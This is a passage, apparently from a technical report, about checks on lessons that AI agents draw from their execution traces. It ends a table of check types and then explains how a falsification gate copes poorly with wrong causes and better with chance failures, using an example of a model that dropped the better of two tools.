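| Claim-to-evidence links | Yes, if the trace contradicts the claim | Only by showing that the evidence is missing | No |
| Falsification gate | Only indirectly, when the resulting lesson fails | Often, when the remedy does not work | Yes |

Wrong causes are the hardest errors to catch, because even the gate tests only whether a remedy works, not whether the explanation is right. Suppose whole-bug assignment succeeds only because the company runs a stronger model for those jobs. The lesson "give the whole bug to one agent" would pass the gate but stop working when the company changed its models.

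The gate does handle bad luck better than the other checks. In Nakayashiki's study, one lesson led a model to abandon the better of two tools after a single chance failure. The report of that failure was true, so the contract, the validity check and the links to the trace would all accept it. The gate would run both tools again. If they succeed 87% and 60% of the time, the worse tool would do better on eight cases only about 6% of the time, and the lesson would still have to pass the other 32 cases.
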